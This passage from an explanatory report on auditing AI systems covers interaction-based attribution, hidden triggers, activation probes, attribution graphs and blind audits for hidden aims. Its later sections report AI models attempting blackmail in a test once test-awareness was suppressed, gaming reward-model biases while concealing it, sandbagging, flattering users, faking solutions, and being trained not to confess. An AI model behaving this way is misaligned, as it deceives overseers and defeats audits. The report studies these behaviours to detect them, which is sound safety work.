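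The argument assumes that the auditor sees more than one set of scores. For k = 1, it uses the scores for one case and for every case that differs from it in a single input. If there are no interactions, these scores give each input's main effect exactly, and the auditor can add the effects up to reproduce the system and answer any question about it. If interactions are possible, the class contains two different systems that have the same scores over some range of cases. An auditor who has only those scores can't tell whether a hypothesis is true if it holds for one system but not the other.

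The second half of the argument holds only if the class includes at least all the systems without interactions and the auditor doesn't already know the interaction, since a known interaction could be subtracted first. The proof also ignores differences between systems that occur with probability zero. Enouen and Liu work out the case k = 1 and say that higher orders follow similarly. "Every hypothesis" is also a demanding standard, because an auditor may be able to use scores to settle the question they care about, even if scores aren't enough to settle every question.

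The theorem is more favorable to scores than the impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerned the scores for one case. In the previous section's example, light was the only input, and a single score did not show that the rating rose and then fell. An auditor who plotted the score for light at every mark from 0 to 9 would see the fall, because a system with one input has no interactions. Enouen and Liu conclude that interactions are the true limitation of Shapley values.

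### How often low orders are enough

Enouen and Liu also suggest a practical check, in which the auditor trains a second model that can only add up the separate effects of single inputs. If this model matches the original system's accuracy, Shapley values are probably trustworthy for that task. If it falls well short, they are leaving something out.

On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 13 inputs, a neural network left 6.59% of the variation in demand unexplained. A model that added single effects left 17.4%, mainly because people travel at different hours on workdays and at weekends. A model that also allowed interactions between small groups of inputs left 6.23%. On a second dataset, where the task was to predict which of seven tree species covers a piece of land, the network was right 80.4% of the time, the model with single effects 72.4%, and the model with small interactions 82.2%.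 The important inputs here were altitude and soil, which are largely redundant because some soils occur only at high altitudes and others only lower down.

Photographs of birds were much harder to reduce to small groups. A neural network identified the right one of 200 species 65.0% of the time. A version that scored each patch separately and added up the scores was right 33.2% of the time. Letting it combine patches in two-by-two blocks raised this to 45.8%, and three-by-three blocks raised it to 46.8%. The network may be relying on interactions between distant patches or between many patches at once, though Enouen and Liu point out that a better additive design might close some of the gap.

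So for an auditor with a table of a dozen columns, curves and heatmaps will probably cover most of what matters. But passing the check doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition is met. Enouen and Liu prove that when inputs are correlated, an additive model can reproduce some systems whose decomposition contains interactions. The system that added two identical reports is an example. Matching accuracy is also weak evidence about rare cases, since a model can get all of them wrong and lose hardly any accuracy.

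### What if the auditor can query anything?

A developer might object that all these limits come from fixed displays. An interactive tool could let the auditor choose any flat, change any detail and see the new result immediately, so in principle nothing would be hidden from the auditor. Every heatmap would have sliders for the variables it leaves out, and an auditor could discover the three-way parity rule by trying all eight combinations.

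This objection is right, and it moves the problem from what the display can show to how many queries the auditor can make. Twenty yes/no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one query per second. Thirty inputs would take 34 years. The auditor cannot stop even just before the end, because without assumptions about the system, the answers so far do not constrain the remaining combinations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the problem as exponentially hard without further assumptions.

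It helps to assume a limit on how many inputs can interact at once. Suppose the auditor knows that a system with 20 yes/no inputs has no interactions among more than two of them. The auditor can query the case where every answer is no, then the 20 cases with a single yes, then the 190 cases with two. These 211 queries determine the effect of every input and every pair, so the auditor can calculate the output for the other 1,048,365 combinations. If three-way interactions are also possible, the auditor needs 1,351 queries. With 1,000 inputs, this method takes 500,501 queries for interactions of up to two inputs and about 167 million for up to three.

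The method also needs very precise measurements of the output. To predict the output when all 20 answers are yes, the auditor has to multiply the output for the all-no case by 171, so an error of 0.01 there becomes an error of 1.71 in the prediction. A language model's outputs can easily vary by 0.01, so a workable method has to tolerate such noise.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

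SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a small number of interactions have much influence, instead of limiting their order. Kang and colleagues call this sparsity. The method treats a prompt as a list of inputs, such as words or sentences, and queries the model repeatedly, each time masking different inputs by replacing them with a blank token.

SPEX then describes the model's output as a sum of parity terms, one for each group of inputs. A term is positive or negative depending on whether an even or odd number of its inputs are masked, and its coefficient sets its size. If each input has a 50% chance of being masked, independently of the rest, these terms are the same as those of the functional ANOVA. The three-way rule for lifts, balconies and pets, which no heatmap could show, needs only one parity term besides the average. Parity terms also keep small errors in the model's answers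 from causing large errors in the coefficients.

The search uses a technique from digital communication. SPEX chooses the masks so that the coefficients of all possible groups are combined into a manageable number of sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the queries with the masks shifted in particular ways. Each shift changes the signs of some coefficients, and the pattern of changes identifies the group of inputs behind a large coefficient. An error-correcting code allows SPEX to read this pattern despite noise. Once SPEX has identified a group, it subtracts that group's contribution from the sums and looks for the next.

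With the settings in the paper, SPEX needs roughly 3,840 × log₂(n) queries for n inputs, or about 38,000 for a prompt of 1,000 words. Earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle about 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on questions about supplied texts with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. For each prompt, they used 10,000 new random masks and measured faithfulness as the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered terms explained. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately.

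In one case study, they told GPT-4o mini about a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley", which appears twice. SPEX found an interaction between both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", suggesting that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" changed little, while replacing all four words reduced the error rate almost to zero. This is good evidence for the interaction because it was tested directly, with real words instead of blanks.

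### Building large interactions from small ones

Running tens of thousands of queries per prompt on a large model takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it also assumes that important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of four words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

The ProxySPEX paper tested this by running SPEX on samples of film reviews and captioned images until its terms explained more than 90% of the variation. It then took the largest terms and removed one input at a time from each term's group of inputs. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms. This supports the assumption for the interactions SPEX had found, but the test doesn't cover the variation that remained unexplained.

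The algorithm masks each input with a probability of one half, queries the model, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the answers. Each tree corrects the errors of those before it, a technique called gradient boosting. The algorithm then converts the trees into parity terms and keeps only the largest. It can also refit their coefficients to the original answers.

| Task | Inputs per prompt | Model |
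|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| Questions about several articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Matching images and captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of queries between 2 and 8 times n log₂(n), or 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was also about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, a linear formula with a separate coefficient for each input. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew, whereas the lasso stopped. On the reviews and the captioned images, about 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full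 set, although a review of 256 words has 32,640 pairs of words alone.

Butler and colleagues also treated the attention heads of a Llama model as inputs and switched off different combinations of them during a history test. In the first three layers, most heads contributed separately. In the last three, interactions, mainly between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect. Switching off one head at a time would therefore miss more in the later layers.

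SPEX and ProxySPEX can both fail when their assumptions don't hold. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity. ProxySPEX's decision trees performed poorly in simulations with interactions between five inputs but none between smaller groups of those inputs. At each step, a tree chooses the single input that most improves its predictions, but with a parity rule, no first choice improves them.

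### One prompt at a time

The 200 terms describe only how one model responds to one prompt when parts of the prompt are missing. A different listing would have different terms, so an auditor who wanted to know how a system treats a thousand listings would have to repeat the search a thousand times and then find a way to combine the results.

Random masks remove about half of a review, and a classifier may react differently to the remaining fragments than to a complete review that says something else. Masking the word "quiet" shows what happens when the word is absent, but not what the system would do if the listing said "noisy". Masking also can't show the effect of anything the prompt doesn't contain.

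*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses interactions to study how a model's output changes when someone rewords the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three kinds of explanation, including interactions between words and between longer stretches of text. No method of calculating the scores was consistently best on all the properties tested. Those experiments used two small, older models, BERT-base and BART-base, so the ranking might differ for current systems.

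Another way to save effort is to test pairs of inputs first, as Xu and colleagues do to sort inputs into groups that interact. For the bicycle rental prediction with 751 non-zero values, their method reduced the interactions to two groups, one for a dry day that was fairly warm for winter and one for a Saturday with little wind. To decide whether two inputs interact, they average the interaction over different sets of other known inputs. Positive and negative effects can cancel out in this average, and the researchers acknowledge that the test may then discard a real interaction. A test that uses only a sample of these sets would also almost certainly miss the interactions in parity of 20 inputs, because a pair shows an interaction only when all 18 of the others are known, which is true of one set in 262,144.

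### What a good fit can miss

A formula that explains nearly all the variation in a system's output may still leave out the behaviour that most worries an auditor.

Suppose a system that rates flats adds one point for a balcony, which half of all flats have, and one point whenever ten particular yes/no conditions all hold. The variance of the balcony's effect is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, all ten hold for 1 flat in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The variance of their effect is 1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024, or about 0.001, which is about 0.4% of the variance from the balcony. A formula that includes the balcony but omits the ten conditions would explain 99.6% of the variation in ratings.

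Random queries will eventually hit the trigger. The chance of at least one hit in N queries is 1 − (1,023/1,024)ᴺ, which reaches 95% at about 3,070 queries. If the trigger has 20 conditions, reaching 95% takes about 3.1 million queries. Rarity doesn't make the trigger less harmful, because whoever planted it may be able to make the conditions hold whenever they like.

A sparse method is likely to discard the trigger even after sampling a mask that activates it. The ten-condition trigger is a sum of 1,024 parity terms, each with a coefficient of 1/1,024. The terms are perfectly hierarchical, but each is so small that a method which keeps only the 200 largest gains little by including them. Checking the formula on new cases doesn't help much either. ProxySPEX checks its formula on 1,000 random masks per prompt, and for a trigger of ten words there is a 38% chance that none of those masks leaves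 all ten in place. A larger check would probably include a few masks that do, but they would hardly change the average.

An auditor should therefore look at the worst errors of a fitted formula as well as its average fit. Once a query has set off the trigger, the auditor can find the conditions by changing one input at a time and noting which changes make the extra point disappear. This takes only one query per input. Nearly all the work is in finding the first case, and a good guess about what the trigger might involve can save more queries than any algorithm.

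### When partial views are enough

Partial views can describe a system completely if only a limited number of its variables interact at a time. If an auditor knows that this limit is two, a full set of heatmaps captures everything, at least when the inputs are independent. When interactions are sparse, partial views can also show interactions among more variables, but they cover only the interactions that the search finds and only the inputs and prompts it samples.

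Knowing the system's structure can help more than either. The secret bonus for the letting agency's flats applies only when the two totals are within a point of each other. Those totals depend on the cheapness, light and quiet of both flats, so the bonus can involve eight variables, counting each flat's agency. An auditor who knows the formula for the totals can calculate the gap between them and treat it as one variable. A heatmap of agency against gap would show the bonus clearly as a narrow strip where the gap is close to zero. Someone who plots the original variables two at a time can't see this interaction.

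How much certainty the auditor needs depends on the purpose. A housing association that wants to forecast most of the system's decisions can use curves, heatmaps and a few hundred terms. If the forecasts are accurate on new listings, an undiscovered rule that affects one decision in a thousand will reduce their accuracy very little. Answering the landlord's question about a lower rent requires no decomposition.

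An average can't rule out a hidden aim, and a sample can rule out only aims that show up often enough. If the assumptions were true, they would let the auditor rule out the rest, but the auditor can't confirm them with the same queries. In any sample of ordinary size, a system with a 20-condition trigger will almost certainly give the same answers as one without it. Evidence that the trigger doesn't exist has to come from elsewhere, such as how the developer built the system or what it computes internally.

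## Can the weighing be read from a network's internal states?

A secret bonus for one letting agency may never show up in a sample of decisions, but the network has to compute it somewhere. An auditor with white-box access can record the network's activations as it chooses between two flats and look for the bonus there. The raw record is too large to read, so the auditor needs a tool to make it understandable.

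### Four ways to read activations

A linear probe tests for one concept, such as whether a flat is quiet. The auditor collects descriptions of quiet and noisy flats, labels them, runs them through the network and saves the activations from one layer. They fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for quiet flats and low for noisy ones. For a new description, the probe gives a single score. Its weights also define a direction in which moving the activations raises the score. Training a probe takes little compute, but each one covers only the concept the auditor thought to label.

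A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes activations from a large body of text and learns to rebuild each list of activations, h, from a small number of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction d, and f is how active it is for the current token. There are usually many more features than activations in the list, but training penalises large values of f, so most features are zero for any one token. The auditor gets a short list of active, unnamed features. A person or another model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a label, such as "complaints about noise". The label can be wrong, and the features never rebuild the activations perfectly.

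An attribution graph also shows how features affect each other. The auditor supplies one prompt and one output, such as the answer "B", and gets a diagram of the features that contributed to that output, with arrows showing their influence.

Other tools describe activations in sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions three kinds. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model itself put it into words, train a model to answer questions about activations, or train a system to describe an activation in text and then rebuild the activation from that text alone. Sentences can express relationships that a list of labels can't, such as the tenant contradicting the landlord. But these methods take more compute, and the descriptions may contain details that have no basis in the activations.

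### Information that is present but not used

Suppose one activation equals a flat's quietness score, but the layers that compute the choice between flats don't use it. A probe will predict the score perfectly from this activation, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that quietness affects the choice.

To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to change it and see how the output changes. If v is the direction for quiet, they can add a multiple of v to the activations (steering) or remove the part of the activations that lies along v (ablation), then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the system picks different flats, the direction affects its choices. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, so the auditor should also try random directions of the same size and check that the model still writes sensible text.

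Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a tool that makes both steps easy. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would change the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get one table of numbers per layer, J. The readout for an activation list h is:

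lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own conversion from final activations to token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outside researchers can use the method.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so it had been using the spider representation. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller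 Haiku 4.5.

A second experiment shows that a model can represent something without using it in every task. The researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all the tasks they tried. After they swapped the model's representation of Spanish for that of French, the model called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. In two other tasks, the representation was equally visible, but changing it made no difference. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

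Conversely, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the character count or for something that depended on it.

### What the lens can say about preferences

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of preferences. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then wrote the start of its answer themselves, using the option it had not chosen. Right after this opening, the word "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the readout, much more so than when the answer began with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. The readout showed a sign of the model's earlier preference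 that its text did not, though this signal seems to have had little effect on what the model wrote.

In a simulated blackmail scenario, an intervention revealed a consideration that did affect a model's decisions. The readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test. After researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. A test result may depend partly on whether the model recognises the test, and an auditor who looked only at its choices could miss this.

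These findings don't show the rate at which a model trades one consideration for another. A readout that lists "light", "rent" and "quiet" shows that the model represents all three, but not how much rent it would trade for a mark of light. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can't show how a model's concepts are connected. It also covers only concepts with single-token names, produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and sometimes lists words that nobody can interpret.

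The larger uncertainty is whether a trade-off would appear in these representations at all. According to Anthropic, models that can't use them still talk normally, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but lose more complex abilities. The researchers can't predict which tasks depend on these representations. Choosing a flat might depend on them, but a preference that training has reinforced many times could operate automatically, as the handling of line breaks did.

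### Reading which value will win

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for conflicts between values directly. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for help knocking down a wasp nest, where a helpful answer might lead to injury. In the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, they included a sentence telling the model which value to put first, and they reversed the order in another version. A separate language model then scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100. The difference between the two scores shows which value the response favored and by how much.

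The study covered ten values, sixteen pairs of them, and five open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. For each pair, Che and Wu fitted a linear probe to the score difference, which gave them a direction in the activations. They then found the single axis that best captured all of these directions and measured how far each one pointed along it. Finally, they gave each value a number, called its loading, chosen so that the difference between two loadings matched the measurement for that pair as closely as possible. The readout for value i against value j is:

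readout = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × position of the activations on the shared axis

Suppose an auditor measures 0.6 for harmlessness against helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty against helpfulness. Loadings of 0.27 for harmlessness, 0.07 for honesty and −0.33 for helpfulness fit both measurements. The harmlessness and honesty loadings differ by 0.20, which gives the auditor a readout for the conflict between those two values without any labelled examples of it. Che and Wu call this a composed readout.

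They measured accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the readout gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen response that violated the stated priority than to a randomly chosen response that did not, counting ties as half. For example, if violations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other responses score 0.7 and 0.3, the violation scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

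An auditor also has to consider how common violations are. A readout with an AUROC of 0.80 might catch 70% of violations while wrongly flagging 25% of other responses. If one response in a hundred is a violation, the readout would raise about 35 false alarms for every violation it caught.

The composed readouts had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models. Che and Wu calculated these separately for each version of the priority sentence, so the readouts could not score higher by detecting which value the prompt put first. The readouts used activations from the whole response, so they show how a conflict was resolved rather than predict it. In three of the four models where the comparison was possible, they did better than a readout built to detect refusals, which suggests that they detect more than refusals. The result for the fourth model was inconclusive.

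Che and Wu used labelled responses from the pair in question to predict violations before the model wrote anything. Across three pairs and the three sizes of Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier based on the prompt's text. These figures combine both versions of the priority sentence, so they can't be compared with those for the composed readouts. A predictor given only the version in force scored 0.69 to 0.72, so the text classifier had learned almost nothing else. That classifier only counted words and pairs of words, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. When both methods had the whole response, the gap was much smaller, at 0.87 to 0.92 against 0.83 to 0.86 for the text classifier.

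Che and Wu next tested whether the axis affects behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they set the activations at one layer to a fixed position along a composed direction, first towards one value and then towards the other. Averaged over eight pairs, this moved the score difference by 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. The composed directions therefore influence the outcome as well as predict it, at least in this model and at this layer.

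It is less clear that they correspond to individual values. When the researchers steered one conflict with a direction fitted to a different pair of values, the shift exceeded 10 points in the intended direction 86% of the time. Much of the effect may come from a general contrast between doing what the user wants and being cautious. The results for protective values, such as privacy, fairness and honesty, are consistent with this explanation. Conflicts between two of these values lay much less along the shared axis than conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy did, and the composed readouts were weaker on them. For fairness against privacy, the loadings often didn't reliably predict which way the readout should point. In three of the five models, they agreed with the directly fitted direction in only 39% to 56% of resamples.

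The loadings are not exchange rates either. Since all pairs share one axis, the difference between two loadings only sets the sign and scale of the readout, and the AUROC doesn't depend on scale. In the largest Qwen model, the loadings of honesty and privacy differed by 0.007, yet the AUROC for that pair was 0.93. Che and Wu note that comparing the strength of different priorities would require further calibration. They also left out responses where the two scores were less than 15 points apart, which are the near-ties where the letting agency's bonus would matter.

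### Tracing one answer through the network

A readout can predict which value will win without showing why. Attribution graphs address this gap. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The researchers trained a replacement with 30 million features to imitate the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. For a given prompt, they added error nodes to make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and copied the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them. With the errors and attention fixed, they could calculate each feature's direct contribution to later features and to the output. They then removed the small contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

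Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

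A graph can also show several influences competing or adding up. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cater to the biases of the graders used in its training, which supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to the graders' biases contributed to this answer, but ordinary recipe features contributed more, perhaps because training had also created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor could therefore find that an aim contributes only weakly to a decision but that the decision would change without it.

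The graphs leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. One reason is that the graphs contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that in two graphs about capital cities from Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, about 83% of the input to the important nodes came from features or from words in the prompt. But because errors accumulate along a path, only about 53% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt.

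The fixed attention patterns are a particular problem for information fusion. A graph might show that a complaint about traffic pushed the model towards flat B, but not why the model drew more from the tenant's review than from the landlord's description. Several newer methods try to explain this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds these interactions to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers graphs of a small Qwen model in which interpretable components replace the attention layers as well as the feed-forward blocks. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds the signals that cause attention by running the model once, without a replacement model.

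These methods show something the graphs can't, but they don't establish that a graph includes everything relevant. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a problem should reassure an auditor only slightly. Blind audits can test whether such tools help auditors who don't know what they are looking for.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

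Even a perfect record of every influence may not have a single correct summary. Researchers often summarise a behaviour with a circuit, and test the circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. Critics object that many different circuits may pass this test, a problem known as non-identifiability.

Suppose a network approves a flat only if it passes six checks. Each check needs a signal from at least one of the units connected to it, and all five units are active for this flat.

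| Unit | Checks it can satisfy |
|---|---|
| P | Damp, heating, locks |
| Q | Wiring, noise, light |
| R | Damp, wiring |
| S | Heating, noise |
| T | Locks, light |

P and Q together satisfy all six checks, so they form a circuit. R, S and T together form another. Each circuit needs all of its units, and the two share none. An auditor who found only one circuit could easily mistake it for the only explanation. Switching off one unit at a time would change nothing, just as removing one of two copied reports changed nothing.

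Real models contain such backups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes components that work like OR gates, where any one input is enough, from those that work like AND gates, where all inputs are necessary. It reports that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. The paper combines two kinds of intervention to identify the gates, which suggests one reply to the objection. The ambiguity in the example comes from asking for a sufficient set of units. An auditor who asks how the units combine gets one answer for this flat, which is that each check has two possible sources. To find that answer, the auditor must switch off units together, as was necessary with attention heads in the ProxySPEX experiments.

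How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Either circuit correctly explains why this flat passed. But if the developer wants to remove a preference for one letting agency and deletes only P and Q, the preference may remain in R, S and T.

A second kind of ambiguity remains even when the auditor knows every component, because the same weight can have more than one meaning. Suppose one unit combines the three reports about noise. It might hold their sum, 15, which the network multiplies by 1, or their average, 5, which it multiplies by 3. Both contribute 15 points to the flat's score. If the unit passes on positive values unchanged, as many do, dividing its incoming weights by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 doesn't change any output. The auditor therefore can't tell from the outgoing weight alone how much the system values quiet.

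This problem prevented choice experiments from separating the value system from the information fusion, but access to the internals may solve it. If the network uses the same internal estimate to choose a flat and to answer the question "How quiet is this flat, out of ten?", its answers give the estimate a scale. The auditor can then measure how each report changes the estimate, which is the fusion, and how a one-mark change in the estimate affects the choice, which is the weight on quiet.

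The method works only if the model uses the same estimate to answer the question and to make the choice. The auditor can test this by changing the estimate and checking whether both outputs change. Gurnee and colleagues found some sharing. They replaced a model's representation of France with that of China, and this one swap could change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps worked poorly for numbers, so they may also work poorly for an estimate of noise on a scale from one to ten.

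### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

An auditor might try to avoid the ambiguity by always looking for the smallest circuit. In the example this would be P and Q, since no single unit satisfies all six checks. An exhaustive search has only 32 combinations to try with five units, but about 10⁹⁰ with 300.

Faster methods exist for some networks, but probably not for all. Finding the fewest units that satisfy every check is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. This means that a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Any set cover problem can be turned into a network like the one above, so finding the smallest circuit in an arbitrary network is at least as hard.

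The result applies when the auditor insists on the smallest circuit and wants a method that works for every possible network. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, and researchers can try to make them easier still by training them to be sparse. The auditor can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. For example, the auditor can switch off units one at a time, keep each one off if the answer stays the same, and stop when no more units can be removed. For n units, this takes at most about n² tests. If the auditor starts with P and then Q, the method leaves R, S and T, a working circuit with one more unit than necessary.

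Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always remove the difficulty. For networks like the one in the table, an auditor can repeatedly pick the unit that satisfies the most remaining checks. With m checks, this takes at most 1 + ln m times the smallest possible number of units. But the guarantee requires that adding a unit never undoes a check, whereas components in a language model can cancel each other out or matter only in combination.

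Many questions don't require a circuit, such as which value will outweigh the others or whether the agency's name affects a particular choice, so this hardness doesn't prevent auditors from answering them.

Ruling out the agency's bonus for every possible listing is hard in general, even with all the weights. A network can implement any rule built from "and", "or" and "not", so checking whether any input would trigger a particular output includes the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-hard. If the bonus depended on one unit with clear connections to the agency's name and the gap between the two totals, anyone who looked at that unit could easily recognise it, but a trained network may not store the bonus this way.

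## Do audits with these tools find what a system is aiming at?

Researchers who test a probe or a lens usually know what they are looking for, but an auditor may not. A blind audit recreates the auditor's position. One team trains a known aim into a model, such as favouring one letting agency's flats when the options are nearly tied. A second team receives the model and has to work out the aim without hints. Because the first team knows the aim, it can check the second team's conclusion, which nobody can do reliably for an aim that arose by accident.

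An aim is much easier to find when the auditor already knows what it is. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three aims in models from two families, one of them to promote a fictional brand of dessert. They ranked the models' internal features by how much more active each one was in conversations that expressed the aim than in ordinary ones. The feature for the planted aim came first in all six runs. But the ranking requires conversations in which the aim is already visible, and an auditor who had those would need the tool less. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately perform below their ability, warns that a method that works well once analysts know which models are underperforming on purpose may still have failed in a blind test.

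### One hidden aim and four teams

Much of the later work builds on a blind audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The chocolate in the soup, from the previous section, is an example of this kind of aim. It is also hard to see from outside because a reward model mostly gives high scores to answers that also help the user.

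*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found what the system was aiming at. The available tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't involve activations, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. A model that has learned not to reveal its aim in its answers may still reveal it when writing as the user.

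So people can find a hidden aim without knowing what it is, but how often they can do so is much less certain. If three of four independent audits succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and these four all examined the same model. The teams can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer. The sandbagging game was also limited, with ten models and a single auditing team. Its report describes such games as a good way to discover how methods fail, but not to get quantitative guarantees. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game.

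Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the audit in Marks and colleagues' study repeatable by having AI agents instead of people examine the same model, because an agent can start again with no memory of its last attempt.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to many models by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. Others flattered every user or faked solutions to impossible programming problems.

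The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and others with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining each behaviour with both ways of planting it and both kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

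The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With each tool, they ran 16 audits per model, for a total of 896.

The most successful tools changed how the agent could prompt the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, as in the earlier audit. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results.

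| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| Records of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

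These figures are generous to the agent, because an auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses on the list was right. The agent also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

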